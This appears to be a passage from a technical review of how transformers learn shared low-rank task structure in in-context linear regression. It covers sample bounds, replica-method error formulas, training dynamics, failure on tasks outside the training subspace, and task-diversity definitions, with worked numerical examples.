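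They prove that, after training on enough tasks, the model can classify inputs in a new task with a small constant error, given about r/R⁴ examples, up to logarithmic factors. Any method that has only the prompt needs at least about d/R⁴, and even a method that knows the true subspace needs about r/R⁴. As with Lu and Yu's network, the argument is that the model succeeds where a method without stored knowledge must fail. But here both parts are proved, and the proof that the model succeeds applies to the weights that gradient descent approaches. Takanami and colleagues also analyse trained weights, in linear attention on low-rank regression tasks. Neither result covers a network with several layers.

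### A decisive test

It is fairly clear that the parameters of Lu and Yu's network contain information about the shared subspace. It is still uncertain whether the network stores this information as a prior, meaning a distinct part of the network that combines with the evidence in the prompt, or has only learned a mapping from prompts to weights that gives the right answers on this family of tasks.

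Labels that no training task could produce would help to show whether a network has learned the prior or only behaves as if it had. Suppose that a network has trained on linear functions whose weights are multiples of (2, −1), and that it receives the prompt (1, 1) → 1, (1, 0) → 5. No multiple of (2, −1) fits both examples. A network that had learned the prior would return the best-fitting multiple, (4.4, −2.2), whereas unrestricted least squares would return (5, −4). A network that had learned only a mapping that works for its training family might return anything.

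Lu and Yu could have run the same test by giving their network random labels and recomputing the covariance of its estimates. The test tasks would then have no low-dimensional structure, so r large eigenvalues followed by a drop to nearly zero would have to come from the network. Raventós and colleagues similarly compared their network with two optimal predictors on prompts where those predictors disagree.

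Inspecting the weights would be an even more direct test. Nearly all the parameter counts that Lu and Yu report include the same 10,101 parameters, regardless of the number of layers or the size of the keys. This number equals d² + d + 1, enough for a d-by-d matrix, a vector of length d and a single number. These parameters could store a subspace and a mean, much as the trainable vector β stores the mean in *In-Context Learning of a Linear Transformer Block*. Lu and Yu didn't inspect the matrix, but if it had r large singular values whose directions matched U, it would be a good candidate for the stored prior.

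*Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms* (2025) shows how such an inspection might work. It trains linear transformers to fill in the missing block of a low-rank matrix, a problem that includes noiseless linear regression as a special case. It then simplifies the trained weights step by step, rounding them and checking which weight matrices are sparse, random or low-rank, until an explicit update rule remains. Each input matrix has its own low-rank structure, so there is no shared subspace to find. Applying the same procedure to Lu and Yu's network could show whether one of its weight matrices contains the subspace.

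Finding the subspace in the weights would still not prove that the network uses it. The decisive test would be to edit the candidate matrix so that it contains a different r-dimensional subspace, leave every other parameter unchanged, and test the network on tasks from both subspaces. If the matrix holds the prior, the edited network should solve tasks from the new subspace with 50 examples and fail on tasks from the old one. If it fails on both, the information about the family is probably spread through all the layers, and "learned the prior" would describe the network's behaviour but not a separate part of the network.

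## How training finds the shared subspace and how many tasks it needs

A network can store a shared subspace only if its training data are enough to identify it. In the flats example, data from one city are not enough, because a single weight vector lies in infinitely many five-dimensional subspaces, so the network has to compare cities. How many cities it needs, and how many flats from each, depends partly on statistics and partly on how transformers train.

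### The statistical minimum

Statisticians study this problem as multi-task learning or meta-learning. Suppose that the training tasks supply N labelled examples in total, and that a new task then arrives with n examples of its own. Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, bound the error on the new task by a quantity of order

dr/N + r/n

The term dr/N is the error from estimating the subspace. Specifying a five-dimensional subspace of a twenty-dimensional space takes r(d − r) = 75 numbers, which dr = 100 slightly overcounts. Examples from every training task help to estimate these numbers, so the term is divided by all N examples. The term r/n is the error from estimating the new task's own coordinates, and only that task's examples can reduce it.

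Without shared structure the error is of order d/n. For the flats, with 10,000 training examples and 50 examples from a new city, the two terms are 0.01 and 0.1, compared with 0.4 for a method that starts from nothing. (These bounds leave out constant factors, so only the comparison means much.)

*Provable Meta-Learning of Linear Representations* (Tripuraneni, Jin and Jordan, 2020) gives a similar bound, dr²/N + r/n. The extra factor of r comes mostly from how the paper scales the weight vectors, since Du and colleagues' bound also contains r² on the same scale.

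Both bounds depend on the number of training tasks T only through N, but both results require the tasks to be spread over the whole subspace. Tripuraneni and colleagues point out that no method can recover a direction that is missing from every training task, so T must be at least r.

Each task can contribute very few examples. Tripuraneni and colleagues' simplest method averages the matrix y²xxᵀ over all the training examples, ignoring which task each came from, and keeps the r leading eigenvectors. For standard Gaussian inputs this average approaches

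2S + (tr S + σ²)I

which has the same eigenvectors as the task covariance S. If the flats' weight vectors have variance 1 in each shared direction and the labels have no noise, the eigenvalues are 7 inside the subspace and 5 outside. The method works because large labels, positive or negative, tend to come from inputs that point along the subspace.

One flat per city is therefore enough to find the shared subspace if there are enough cities, even though one flat is too few to estimate any city's weights. *Meta-learning of shared linear representations beyond well-specified linear regression* (2025) studies this extreme case and notes that it is often easier to collect many tasks with few examples each than a few tasks with many examples each.

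*Sample Efficient Linear Meta-Learning by Alternating Minimization* (2021) notes that fitting the subspace and the tasks' coordinates together is NP-hard in the worst case, so there is probably no fast method that works in every case. The problem is much easier when the inputs are random and the tasks are well spread. Tripuraneni and colleagues prove that every local minimum of a suitably regularised training loss is then close to the true subspace, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a local minimum far from it.

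These methods assume that the tasks share an r-dimensional subspace and search for it directly. A transformer is trained only to reduce its error on the labels it has to predict, and it may need far more data.

### Counting tasks and prompts when nothing is shared

Lu and colleagues studied tasks that share no subspace. They calculated how well one layer of linear attention performs after training on P prompts whose weight vectors come from a list of T Gaussian draws. P and T can differ because a task may recur in many prompts, each time with new inputs. They let d grow while keeping n/d, T/d and P/d² fixed. P has to grow with d² because the layer has about d² parameters to fit.

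When prompts are long and tasks plentiful, the error on new tasks depends only on the noise and on τ = P/d²:

- 1 − τ + σ²/(1 − τ) if τ is below 1
- σ²τ/(τ − 1) if τ is above 1

With σ² = 0.01, the error is 0.52 at τ = 0.5, rises to 1.01 at τ = 0.99 and falls to 0.02 at τ = 2. For comparison, always predicting zero gives an error of about 1. The error peaks where the layer has just enough parameters to fit every training label, including the noise. A ridge penalty on the parameters flattens the peak. Lu and colleagues don't expect the peak in language models, which are rarely trained on the same data twice.

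The number of distinct tasks, T, matters separately. Lu and colleagues measure the gap between the error on new tasks and the error on listed ones. For long prompts and little noise, this gap approaches 1 − T/d when T is below d, and zero when T is above d. Here 1 − T/d is the average fraction of a new random weight vector's squared length that lies outside the span of the T listed ones, which covers T of the d dimensions.

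With shorter prompts, the gap shrinks more gradually, roughly in proportion to d/T. Lu, Letey and colleagues compare this with the list predictor in a workshop version of the same work, *In-Context Learning by Linear Attention*. The list predictor's gap shrinks much more slowly, at the rate already given for finite lists.

Lu and colleagues also trained transformers with softmax attention and multilayer perceptrons, in 20, 40 and 80 dimensions. The error again peaked at a number of prompts that grew roughly as d², with fitted exponents between 1.66 and 2.13 depending on the architecture. The gap between new and listed tasks again closed at a roughly constant T/d, somewhat below 1. This ratio isn't comparable with Raventós and colleagues' threshold. Some derivations rest on heuristic steps, so the simulations are an important part of the evidence.

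Wu and colleagues bound the excess error of a similar layer by about d²/T. Every prompt in their setup contains a new task, so T equals P, and the bound doesn't show whether the layer needs d² tasks or only d² prompts. It is therefore consistent with the earlier result that the layer needs on the order of d² prompts, which can reuse on the order of d tasks.

Wu and colleagues' bound also improves when the inputs are effectively low-dimensional. If the inputs vary equally in s directions and not at all in the others, s² replaces d². If their variance halves from each direction to the next, the bound is about (n² + log²T)/T, which doesn't depend on d. These improvements come from structure in the inputs, not in the tasks.

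### Three parts of a prediction

Takanami and colleagues extend Lu and colleagues' kind of calculation to tasks that share a subspace. They train the one-matrix layer on P prompts, with tasks drawn from a list of T that all lie in the same r-dimensional subspace, and test it on prompts with clean labels. The layer is not given r or the subspace, and the training loss has no penalty term.

With finitely many training prompts, the learned matrix A is the projection onto the subspace plus some random error. Takanami and colleagues show that a prediction accordingly splits into three parts:

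- The projected estimate, which comes from the prompt's average of y_i x_i projected onto the subspace, is the useful part.
- Memorisation noise comes from errors in A inside the subspace. It is small when the estimated task resembles the training tasks and larger when it points in a direction in which they varied little.
- Structure noise comes from errors in A outside the subspace. It is proportional to the component of the prompt's average that the projection should have removed.

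The name "memorisation noise" is a little misleading, since the listed tasks affect this layer only through their covariance. But A is most accurate in the directions that the listed tasks cover best, so the noise is still smaller on those tasks than on new ones.

In simulations with d = 60, r = 54 and T = 90, longer prompts improved the projected estimate but increased the memorisation noise on new tasks from the family. Takanami and colleagues attribute the increase to overfitting to the training tasks.

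Longer prompts affect structure noise in two opposing ways. If the training labels are noisy, longer training prompts make A less accurate outside the subspace, because they give the layer less variation there from which to learn what to ignore. But longer test prompts leave less of a family task's estimate outside the subspace. In the simulations, structure noise fell with prompt length for tasks within the family, but it dominated the error for unrestricted tasks, whose estimates have a large component outside the subspace at any prompt length.

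The same effect appears in Lu and colleagues' formulas. When T is below d, the training tasks span only part of the space, and new tasks extend beyond it. If the labels are also noisy, the error on new tasks grows without limit as prompts get longer, unless a ridge penalty keeps the parameters small.

### Why perfect information about the tasks can hurt

Takanami and colleagues found that when r was below d, training on finite prompts gave lower error on new tasks from the family than training on infinitely long ones, even though longer prompts identify each task more accurately. To represent infinitely long prompts, they replaced the average of y_i x_i in each training prompt with the exact weight vector w. They used d = 40, 60 tasks and 2,400 training prompts, and tested on prompts of 160 examples. Training with the exact w left the error high whenever r was below d. Among finite training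 prompts, longer ones gave lower error.

The problem appears in the two-dimensional example when all the tasks are multiples of (2, −1). Training on exact weight vectors requires only that A leave (2, −1) unchanged. It doesn't constrain what A does to the perpendicular vector (1, 2), because that vector never reaches the layer during training. Gradient descent therefore leaves A's effect on (1, 2) as it was at initialization.

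Now give the trained layer the prompt (1, 1) → 1. Its average is

(1, 1) = 0.2·(2, −1) + 0.6·(1, 2)

For the query (3, 2), the first component contributes 0.8 to the prediction, and the second should contribute nothing. But if the initial matrix happens to map (1, 2) to (5, 5), the second component adds 0.6 × 25 = 15.

Ordinary training prompts prevent this because their averages are never exact. Some of each average falls along (1, 2), where it is unrelated to the right answer and only adds error, so training lowers the loss by shrinking A in that direction. This has the same effect as a ridge penalty. In the formula for the best one-layer matrix, it corresponds to the term ((tr S + σ²)/n)I, which stops the matrix from being singular. Takanami and colleagues calculate that the penalty weakens as 1/n. Longer prompts therefore allow a more accurate fit while still removing the unwanted directions,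 since the penalty vanishes only at infinite length.

The failure also depends on where training starts. If A starts at zero, gradient descent on exact weight vectors never gives it any component outside the span of the training tasks, and A reaches the projection without noise. Takanami and colleagues started from a random matrix much larger than the projection it had to learn. Their experiment shows that training on exact weight vectors doesn't correct a bad starting point, not that it makes the subspace impossible to learn. Weight decay should also solve the problem, because it shrinks the parts of A that the data don't determine.

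### The change at r = T

With fewer than r training tasks, the layer can learn only the part of the subspace that those tasks span. Takanami and colleagues calculate how the error changes at r = T when the training prompts are very long, the labels are noiseless and there are more than d² prompts.

Let s = min(r, T)/d, the fraction of all dimensions that the training tasks span. Let p = P/d², and let a = n/d for the prompts used in testing. The error on a listed task is

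E = (s/a) · (1 + (1 − s)/(p − 1))

When T is at least r, the factor s/a equals r/n, the same error from estimating r coordinates that appears in the multi-task bounds. The bracket adds the error from having a limited number of training prompts.

A new task from the family has the same error E if r is at most T. If r is above T, its error is larger by

(1 − T/r) · (1 + s/(p − 1))

The factor 1 − T/r is the average share of the new task that lies outside the span of the listed ones. With r = d it becomes Lu and colleagues' 1 − T/d. For a task from all d dimensions, the error is

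1 − 2s + (1 + a)E

Takanami and colleagues plot these formulas with T/d = 0.5, a = 4 and a density of 8, which means 8d training prompts for each listed task. Then p = 8 × 0.5 = 4. At r/d = 0.25, the tasks span a quarter of the dimensions, so s = 0.25 and

E = 0.0625 × (1 + 0.75/3) = 0.078

For an unrestricted task, the error is 1 − 0.5 + 5 × 0.078 = 0.891. At r/d = 0.75 there are too few tasks to span the subspace, so s stays at 0.5 and E = 0.125 × (1 + 0.5/3) = 0.146. A new task from the family adds 0.333 × 1.167 = 0.389 to E, for a total of 0.535.

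In 20 dimensions, these settings give 10 training tasks, 1,600 training prompts and 80 examples in each test prompt. A model that always predicted zero would score 1.

| Type of task | r = 5 (r/d = 0.25) | r = 10 (0.5) | r = 15 (0.75) | r = 20 (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed in training | 0.078 | 0.146 | 0.146 | 0.146 |
| New, within the family | 0.078 | 0.146 | 0.535 | 0.729 |
| Drawn from all 20 dimensions | 0.891 | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.729 |

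Takanami and colleagues call the change at r = T a phase transition. Above that point, the error on new tasks from the family rises about nine times as fast with r, though it doesn't jump there.

In the table, when r is below T, a smaller subspace makes the layer better at its own family but worse at unrestricted tasks, because the layer discards more of each unrestricted task. Takanami and colleagues recommend training near r = T, where performance on unrestricted tasks is best for that number of tasks and error within the family is still fairly low.

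In practice, the task family usually determines r, and whoever trains the model chooses how many tasks to train on. If r = 5 and the total number of training prompts stays at 1,600, the formulas give an error of about 0.47 on a new city after training on three cities. With five training cities the error is 0.078, and adding more doesn't reduce it further, so under these ideal conditions the number of tasks needed is exactly r.

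### Why more than r tasks can still help

The threshold of r tasks assumes very long, noiseless training prompts. A list of r tasks spans the subspace but covers some of its directions very thinly. Takanami and colleagues derive how much the listed tasks vary in each direction. It follows that in high dimensions, the direction with the least variation has a fraction

(1 − √(r/T))²

of the average variance. At T = r this is zero. At T = 2r it is about 9 per cent, and at T = 10r about 47 per cent.

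Thin coverage matters when training prompts are short, because the layer shrinks its estimate most in the directions where the training tasks vary least. For the flats with 20 clean examples per training prompt, the best layer for the whole family keeps 77 per cent of the evidence in each shared direction. A layer optimised for 10 cities would keep only about 25 per cent in the direction those cities cover worst, and one optimised for 50 cities would keep about 63 per cent. So in practice T seems to need to be several times r, because T = r leaves little margin.

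The shared structure greatly reduces the number of distinct tasks the layer needs but does little to reduce the number of training prompts. These formulas require P to exceed d², even if r is tiny, because the layer fits a full d-by-d matrix and has no built-in preference for low-rank ones. With d = 1,000 and r = 5, that is more than a million prompts, each containing many labelled examples. The multi-task bound is of order dr, or 5,000 labelled examples in total, although constant factors could raise this considerably.

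### How far to trust the calculation

Takanami and colleagues obtained their error formulas with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics for averaging over random training data. One of its steps has no rigorous justification, so they present the formulas as results and not as theorems. (Their description of how the listed tasks vary across directions is a proved theorem.)

In their simulations at d = 40, with training prompts 200 times as long as the dimension, the errors closely follow the predicted curves for all three kinds of task. The change at r = T is smooth at that length, and the theory predicts that it will sharpen as training prompts get longer. The simulations use the same simplified layer as the theory, so they support the calculation but can't show that a full transformer behaves the same way.

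Takanami and colleagues therefore also trained one layer of softmax attention, with d = 20, T = 10 and a density of 3. As r decreased, its error fell on both listed tasks and new family tasks, so this layer used the shared structure too. The error on listed tasks levelled off as r approached d, much as in the linear theory. But the experiment showed no sharp transition, and the error on unrestricted tasks stayed above the random-guessing baseline.

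The transition may be missing only because the training prompts were too short, as Takanami and colleagues suggest, since linear attention also needs very long prompts to show it. They did not test longer prompts. The poor result on unrestricted tasks doesn't distinguish softmax from linear attention either. With T/d = 0.5 and a density of 3, p is only 1.5, and the linear formula also gives an error above 1 for every r. The softmax experiment therefore supports the general trend but provides little evidence on whether anything special happens at r = T.

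### The order in which training finds directions

The formulas so far describe a layer at the end of training. During training, the layer learns some directions long before others, and the order depends on how it represents its matrix.

If training adjusts the single matrix A directly, the loss is quadratic in A's entries, and each combination of parameters approaches its final value exponentially, at a rate given by an eigenvalue of the curvature of the loss. Bai and Huang solve this case for a finite set of training prompts. When P is half the number of parameters, half of the eigenvalues are zero, and the corresponding combinations keep their initial values unless the loss includes weight decay. Training on exact weight vectors fails for much the same reason.

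Real attention layers multiply several trainable matrices together, which changes how the loss falls during training. *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2025) studies two versions of a linear-attention layer with several heads, starting from small weights and assuming unlimited training prompts. When a single matrix replaces the product of each head's key and query matrices, the loss stays flat for a while and then drops abruptly once. When each head has separate key and query weights, as in a standard transformer, the loss falls in a series of steps.

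Each step adds one direction. In Zhang and colleagues' main example, the inputs have four dimensions with variances of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, each prompt has 31 examples, and each of the four heads has a single key vector and a single query vector. Training proceeds as follows:

1. All the weights are close to zero and the loss is about 1.
2. The key and query of one head grow and line up with the direction of greatest input variance. The loss drops to about 0.64.
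3. A second head does the same for the next direction, and the loss drops to 0.38.
4. The remaining two heads follow in turn, with losses of 0.21 and 0.14.

If training stops partway, the layer performs regression using only the directions it has learned so far, a method called principal component regression. Heads with more than one key and query vector learn several directions in quick succession, which shortens or removes some of the plateaus.

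The reason for the order is that small weights grow slowly and speed up as they get larger. According to *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), the component k of a key vector along a direction with input variance λ at first grows roughly as

dk/dt = λ²k²

The time to escape from a small starting value is then proportional to 1/λ². A direction with variance 0.1 takes about 16 times as long as one with variance 0.4, so the strong directions finish growing when the weak ones have barely started.

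These are directions of the inputs. Zhang and colleagues draw the weight vectors from a standard Gaussian in every dimension, so the tasks in their experiment have no shared subspace. But the λ² in the growth law comes from the average product of the query's label, the query and the prompt's estimate, and this average also depends on the tasks. For input covariance C and task covariance S, it equals CSC. When S is the identity, this reduces to C², which gives λ². If the inputs vary equally in all directions, it reduces to S, and the same reasoning implies that the layer first learns the directions in which tasks vary most. Nothing would drive growth in directions outside the shared subspace.

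For the flats, a layer trained on unlimited cities should then learn all five shared directions at about the same speed, because the weight vectors vary equally in each. With a finite list of cities, the variance differs between directions. When T = 2r, the formula for high dimensions gives about 34 times as much variance in the best-covered direction as in the worst-covered one. The worst-covered direction would take about 34 times as long to emerge, so a training run that stopped early could miss it even though the tasks span the whole subspace.

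Zhang and colleagues found the same contrast in experiments with softmax attention. The loss fell in one abrupt drop with the merged key-query matrix and in several drops with separate keys and queries. Larger initial weights shortened the plateaus, and with the largest they tried, the loss decayed exponentially.

Learning directions one at a time could also reduce the number of prompts needed. A layer that starts small and has learned only five directions has a rank-five matrix, which takes on the order of dr numbers to specify instead of d². If training stopped before the layer began to fit noise in the other directions, it might find the subspace with far fewer than d² prompts. Zhang and colleagues' theory can't confirm this because it assumes unlimited prompts, and Takanami and colleagues' formulas describe a fully trained layer with no preference for low rank.

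## What happens on tasks outside the shared subspace

A layer that has learned the shared subspace has also learned to discard everything outside it. Suppose again that every training task is a multiple of (2, −1). A new task has the weight vector (3, 1), the sum of (2, −1) and the perpendicular vector (1, 2). Given a long prompt, a layer that projects onto the line through (2, −1) keeps (2, −1) and drops (1, 2), so it predicts 4 for the query (3, 2) when the right answer is 11. More examples don't correct the error, although least squares would need only two to find the right weights.

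### A tilted subspace

Kwon and colleagues calculated this error for a whole subspace of new tasks. Their test subspace has the same dimension r as the training subspace but lies at an angle θ to it, so each of its basis vectors has the form

cos θ · (a training direction) + sin θ · (a new direction)

Projecting onto the training subspace keeps the cosine part and loses the sine part. Each of the r coordinates has variance 1, so as prompts get longer the error approaches

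r sin²θ + σ²

If the angle differs between basis vectors, the first term becomes the sum of their sin² values. A test subspace that shares four of the flats' five directions and replaces the fifth with a perpendicular one therefore has an error of 1, compared with 5 if all five are replaced this way.

The table below applies their exact formula for finite prompts to d = 20 and r = 5, with 200 clean examples in each training and test prompt. Always predicting zero would give an error of 5.

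| Angle from the training subspace | Trained on one subspace | Same, with unlimited prompts | Trained on two perpendicular subspaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.15 | 0 | 0.26 |
| 30° | 1.39 | 1.25 | 0.26 |
| 60° | 3.87 | 3.75 | 0.26 |
| 90° | 5.12 | 5 | 0.26 |

Kwon and colleagues also trained a six-layer GPT-2 on a single subspace, using prompts of 150 clean examples. With enough examples in the test prompt, its error at each angle matched r sin²θ, so the failure isn't limited to linear attention.

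This result is evidence against the view that training produces a general regression procedure. With 150 noiseless examples and 20 unknowns, least squares recovers the weight vector exactly at every angle, so the network had enough information, but its learned prior overrode the data. The shared-prior view predicts this failure, as does the view that transformers only select among kinds of task they were trained on.

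A Bayes-optimal predictor with the same prior would have solved any of the test tasks from 20 examples, but the network did not learn to do so. In these experiments the training tasks also had a variance of 0.00001 in every direction, and the labels had no noise. The Bayes-optimal predictor penalises unusual weight vectors by σ²S⁻¹, which is zero when the noise variance σ² is zero, however small the variances in S. The network instead behaved as if the very small variance outside the shared subspace were zero, probably because learning otherwise would barely have reduced its error. The fifteen outside directions contributed only 0.00015 to an average squared error of about 5.

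The network's behaviour would be much more reasonable if the labels were slightly noisy. With a noise variance of σ² = 0.01 and 150 examples, even the Bayes-optimal predictor would keep only about 13 per cent of the evidence in a direction outside the shared subspace.

### Training on two subspaces

The last column of the table comes from Kwon and colleagues' other training prior, an equal mixture of two perpendicular subspaces like those of the coastal and inland cities. The tilted subspaces lie between the two, within the span of the training tasks. Without noise, the layer's error is

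r(2r + 1)/(n + 2r + 1)

and the angle has dropped out. Kwon and colleagues suggest that this explains many reports of in-context learning "out of distribution", because the supposedly new tasks lay within the span of the old ones. As an illustration they take a published example in which the test tasks have rotated axes and unequal variances. Training had covered all five dimensions of the problem, and the error duly falls towards zero.

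Training on more families makes the layer somewhat less accurate on the original one. For K perpendicular subspaces, K replaces the 2 in the formula. On a city from the original family, the error is 0.15 after training on that family alone, 0.26 with two families, and 0.48 with four, whose subspaces together fill all twenty dimensions. The layer trained on two families does better than the layer trained on one once the test subspace tilts by more than about 9 degrees.

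The layer's success on tasks between the subspaces hardly counts as insight, because the layer stores only the total covariance of its training tasks and so could not learn that the tasks in between were unusual.

A Bayes-optimal predictor for two exact subspaces would do worse on a task at 45 degrees. With slightly noisy labels, it would settle on one of the subspaces as the prompt grew and project the task onto it, giving an error of 2.5. But it would do much better on short prompts from the trained families.

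GPT-2 could in principle have learned to tell the two subspaces apart. Kwon and colleagues found that a GPT-2 trained on both had an error close to zero at every angle, given a long enough prompt. This counts against the strictest form of the selection view, on which the network has to use one family or the other.

It doesn't show what the network learned instead. The network may have stored the ten-dimensional span, or it may have learned least squares, which also succeeds on long, clean prompts. It could even be close to Bayes-optimal for its actual training prior, including the tiny variances. Testing mixed tasks on short prompts and tasks from outside both subspaces, as suggested earlier for coastal and inland cities, could narrow this down. But Kwon and colleagues base their conclusion on long prompts, and they tested the networks trained on both subspaces only on tasks within the span.

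### Repairing the missing directions

Kwon and colleagues also show that low-rank adaptation (LoRA) easily repairs the single-subspace failure in a linear-attention layer. LoRA keeps the trained weights fixed and adds a product of two thin matrices to them. They prove that a rank-r correction to the product of the key and query matrices is enough to cover both subspaces, because the original weights already cover one. When they fine-tuned the layer on tasks from the combined span, gradient descent found essentially this correction in all five runs.

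This is close to the editing test proposed above for Lu and Yu's network. In a single layer, adding five directions to one matrix necessarily adds five directions to the space of tasks the layer can solve. The same experiment on a deep network would show whether its prior is also located in one place.

### Cosines and polynomials

The same pattern appears with curved functions. Kwon and colleagues trained a GPT-2 on multiples of cos πx, with a single input x between 0 and 1. Its error rose as they added more of cos 2πx and cos 3πx to the test functions. They trained another GPT-2 on multiples of all three cosines, but with only one cosine per prompt, and describe its error as negligible on every mixture of the three. They got the same results with the first three Hermite polynomials, which up to scale are x, x² − 1 and x³ − 3x.

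These functions are nonlinear in x but linear in their three coefficients, so the idea of a span still applies. The network must also learn the three curves. Once it has, it can apparently combine them without being trained to.

Other experiments suggest that combining is harder. Yadlowsky and colleagues' network failed on sums of lines and cosine waves, but its waves had many different frequencies, so no small set of fixed curves spanned them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues' experiment with sines and cosines is a closer match. Their network that had never trained on sums did much worse on them than the one that had, but its squared error of 0.051 might also be called negligible. The two results may therefore differ more in how they were described than in how well the networks did.

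### Directions that training covered thinly

Real task families are seldom confined to an exact subspace. More often, the tasks vary a lot in some directions and a little in others. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, calculated the error of a linear-attention layer for any combination of training covariance and test covariance, with limited numbers of training tasks and prompts. The error has two parts:

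- The scalar part depends on the test tasks only through their average size.
- The misalignment part is tr(S_test K)/d, where K has the same eigenvectors as the training covariance but orders their eigenvalues the opposite way.

K is therefore largest in the directions where the training tasks varied least, and error is higher on test tasks that point further in those directions. The simplest matrix with this property is the inverse of the training covariance. K also accounts for how imperfectly a layer learns that covariance from few tasks, short prompts or noisy labels.

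A similar split works for the tilted subspace. With unlimited training data and clean labels, the error of a layer with matrix A is

(tr S_test/n) · tr A² + tr[S_test((I − A)² + A²/n)]

In the case with 200 examples per prompt, the first term is 0.12 at every angle. The second is 0.03 at 0 degrees, 1.27 at 30 and 5.00 at 90, so misalignment causes nearly all the error at 30 and 90 degrees.

Letey and colleagues then tested the measure on a two-layer transformer with softmax attention and MLPs. They trained it on 20-dimensional tasks whose variance fell off as a power law, and tested it on tasks whose variance fell off faster or slower, or was confined to a few directions. Ranking the test distributions by misalignment gave almost the same order as ranking them by the transformer's error, with a rank correlation of 0.99. The simpler measure tr(S_test S_train⁻¹), which penalizes test variance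 in directions that were rare in training, reached 0.96, so this penalty accounts for most of the predictive power. Centered kernel alignment, a standard similarity measure that treats training and test tasks symmetrically, reached only 0.39.

With 40 examples for 20 unknowns in each test prompt, least squares would have had the same average error on every test distribution, because that error depends only on the noise and the inputs. A consistent ordering of the transformer's errors by alignment is evidence that it relied on a prior. But a rank correlation doesn't show how heavily it did so, since tiny differences in error would give the same ranking as large ones. The test distributions also shared their axes with the training distribution and differed only in how much the tasks varied along each axis.

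Letey and colleagues show that training on the same task distribution used for testing often doesn't give the lowest error, even though misalignment can raise it. When there are few training tasks, their formulas give a lower error if those tasks are more concentrated in the main directions than the test tasks are. The layer then learns a few important directions well instead of learning all of them badly. In the flats example, someone who could collect data from only a handful of cities might do best to choose cities that differ mainly in the most important factors. The advantage fades as the number of tasks grows, and too much concentration raises the error again.

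Training on more tasks can also increase the error on test tasks that point in directions rare in training. This is related to the trade-off that Takanami and colleagues found between performance on a layer's own family of tasks and on unrestricted tasks.

These results support the shared-prior view in the sense that what the layer stores about the tasks determines where it succeeds. They also weaken the idea that the layer should ideally store the true prior. With limited data it can't learn the true prior, and a deliberately narrower one may work better.

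### When the span is not enough

Larger networks can fail on tasks in the span of their training tasks, although the results for linear attention suggest that a transformer can solve any such task. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, networks trained on a range of directions narrower than about 120 degrees failed outside that range, even with 50 noise-free examples for 10 unknowns. The tasks they failed on were still in the span, because even a narrow range contains d linearly independent directions, where d is the number of weights, and these span every possible weight vector.

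The one-matrix layer could not fail in this way. Reversing the sign of w reverses every label and therefore the layer's prediction, so its error is the same on −w as on w. After training on a 15-degree range, it would do just as well on tasks pointing the opposite way. The transformers trained on narrow ranges did badly on those tasks because they had learned which side of the origin the training tasks were on, which a covariance can't represent. As with the two subspaces, linear attention does well on these tasks because it can't learn some of the structure in the training tasks.

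The 120-degree threshold is surprisingly stable, though nobody has yet explained it. It was the same for networks with two, three and ten layers, and label noise with variance 0.25 raised it only to about 135 degrees. It also doesn't seem to depend on the fraction of all directions that training covers. A 120-degree range contains about 94 per cent of directions in ten dimensions but only 75 per cent in three, and the threshold was about the same in both.

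Below the threshold, the networks behaved as the shared-prior view predicts. Those trained on narrow ranges beat least squares within their range when prompts were short. The one trained on a 15-degree range did worse than least squares on long prompts, even for tasks within that range. Above the threshold, the networks performed much like least squares in every direction, although their error did not fall to exactly zero after ten clean examples.

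The change between the two was not all-or-nothing. Once the training range reached about 45 degrees, networks already did better on tasks pointing the opposite way than the Bayes-optimal predictor for that range. They could also solve tasks with shorter weight vectors than any they had trained on.

The paper also varied the number of training tasks from 4 to 2,048 across 480 networks. Networks trained on too few tasks failed on new ones, even within the training range. Classification and a small nonlinear regression problem showed similar transitions, at angles between about 60 and 135 degrees.

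The paper contrasts its positive result with *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression* (Hill, Eyre and Creager, 2025), in which networks failed on weight vectors perpendicular to all those in training. The two results are compatible because perpendicular vectors lie outside the span of the training vectors, so nothing in training taught the networks to handle them.

Even with full coverage, a transformer may not learn a standard algorithm. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) trained a 12-layer transformer on problems with 20 equations and 5 unknowns, then changed the distribution of the targets. Gradient descent would still have worked, but the transformer's error rose sharply. The paper's own alternative model, applied repeatedly, had an error 10,000 times smaller on such targets.

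A single network may also contain more than one of the mechanisms that the three views describe. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* studied the activations of small transformers on several toy problems, including linear regression. On trained tasks, the activations were close to a blend of stored patterns, one per task, each weighted by roughly the probability a Bayesian would give that task. On new tasks, they moved into a nearly perpendicular set of directions, which appeared only when the training tasks were diverse enough. This suggests that selection and a more general procedure can coexist. But the study doesn't show that a network can find a direction missing from its training tasks, because the perpendicular directions are in the network's activations, not in the space of weight vectors, and the new regression tasks came from a space that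 training had covered fully.

### Tasks that are matrices

In all these experiments, a task is a single weight vector and the label is a single number. Cole, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning of Linear Systems*, studied tasks in which the output is itself a vector, y = Wx, so that the task is a d-by-d matrix W. Such problems arise, for example, when a computer approximates the solution of a differential equation. For inputs with equal variance in every direction and long prompts, one layer of linear attention predicts

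ŷ = P W Q x

where P and Q are trained matrices. It succeeds if PWQ = W for every task. Setting both P and Q to the identity always works, but depending on the training tasks, other choices may work as well.

Suppose that every training matrix is diagonal, and let P be diagonal with entries 2 and 1, and Q diagonal with entries ½ and 1. For any diagonal W, the factors 2 and ½ cancel, so the training error is zero. But on the task that swaps the two coordinates of the input, the layer maps (1, 1) to (2, ½), when the right answer is (1, 1).

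Cole and colleagues turn this into a definition of task diversity. A set of training tasks is diverse relative to a set of test tasks if any parameters that are optimal for the training tasks, given unlimited data, are also optimal for the test tasks. The diagonal tasks don't meet this condition. They prove that a layer trained on diverse tasks generalises to the test tasks as prompts and training data grow.

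In one experiment, a layer trained only on multiples of the identity matrix was tested on more varied matrices. It generalised when training started with P and Q near the identity, but did worse when training started near another optimal solution. When several solutions fit the training data, success on new tasks depends on where training starts.

Their definition of diversity also fits the single-subspace case. With unlimited prompts, the identity and the projection are both optimal for the training tasks, but only the identity works outside the subspace. Training on two subspaces, by contrast, is diverse relative to all tasks in their span.

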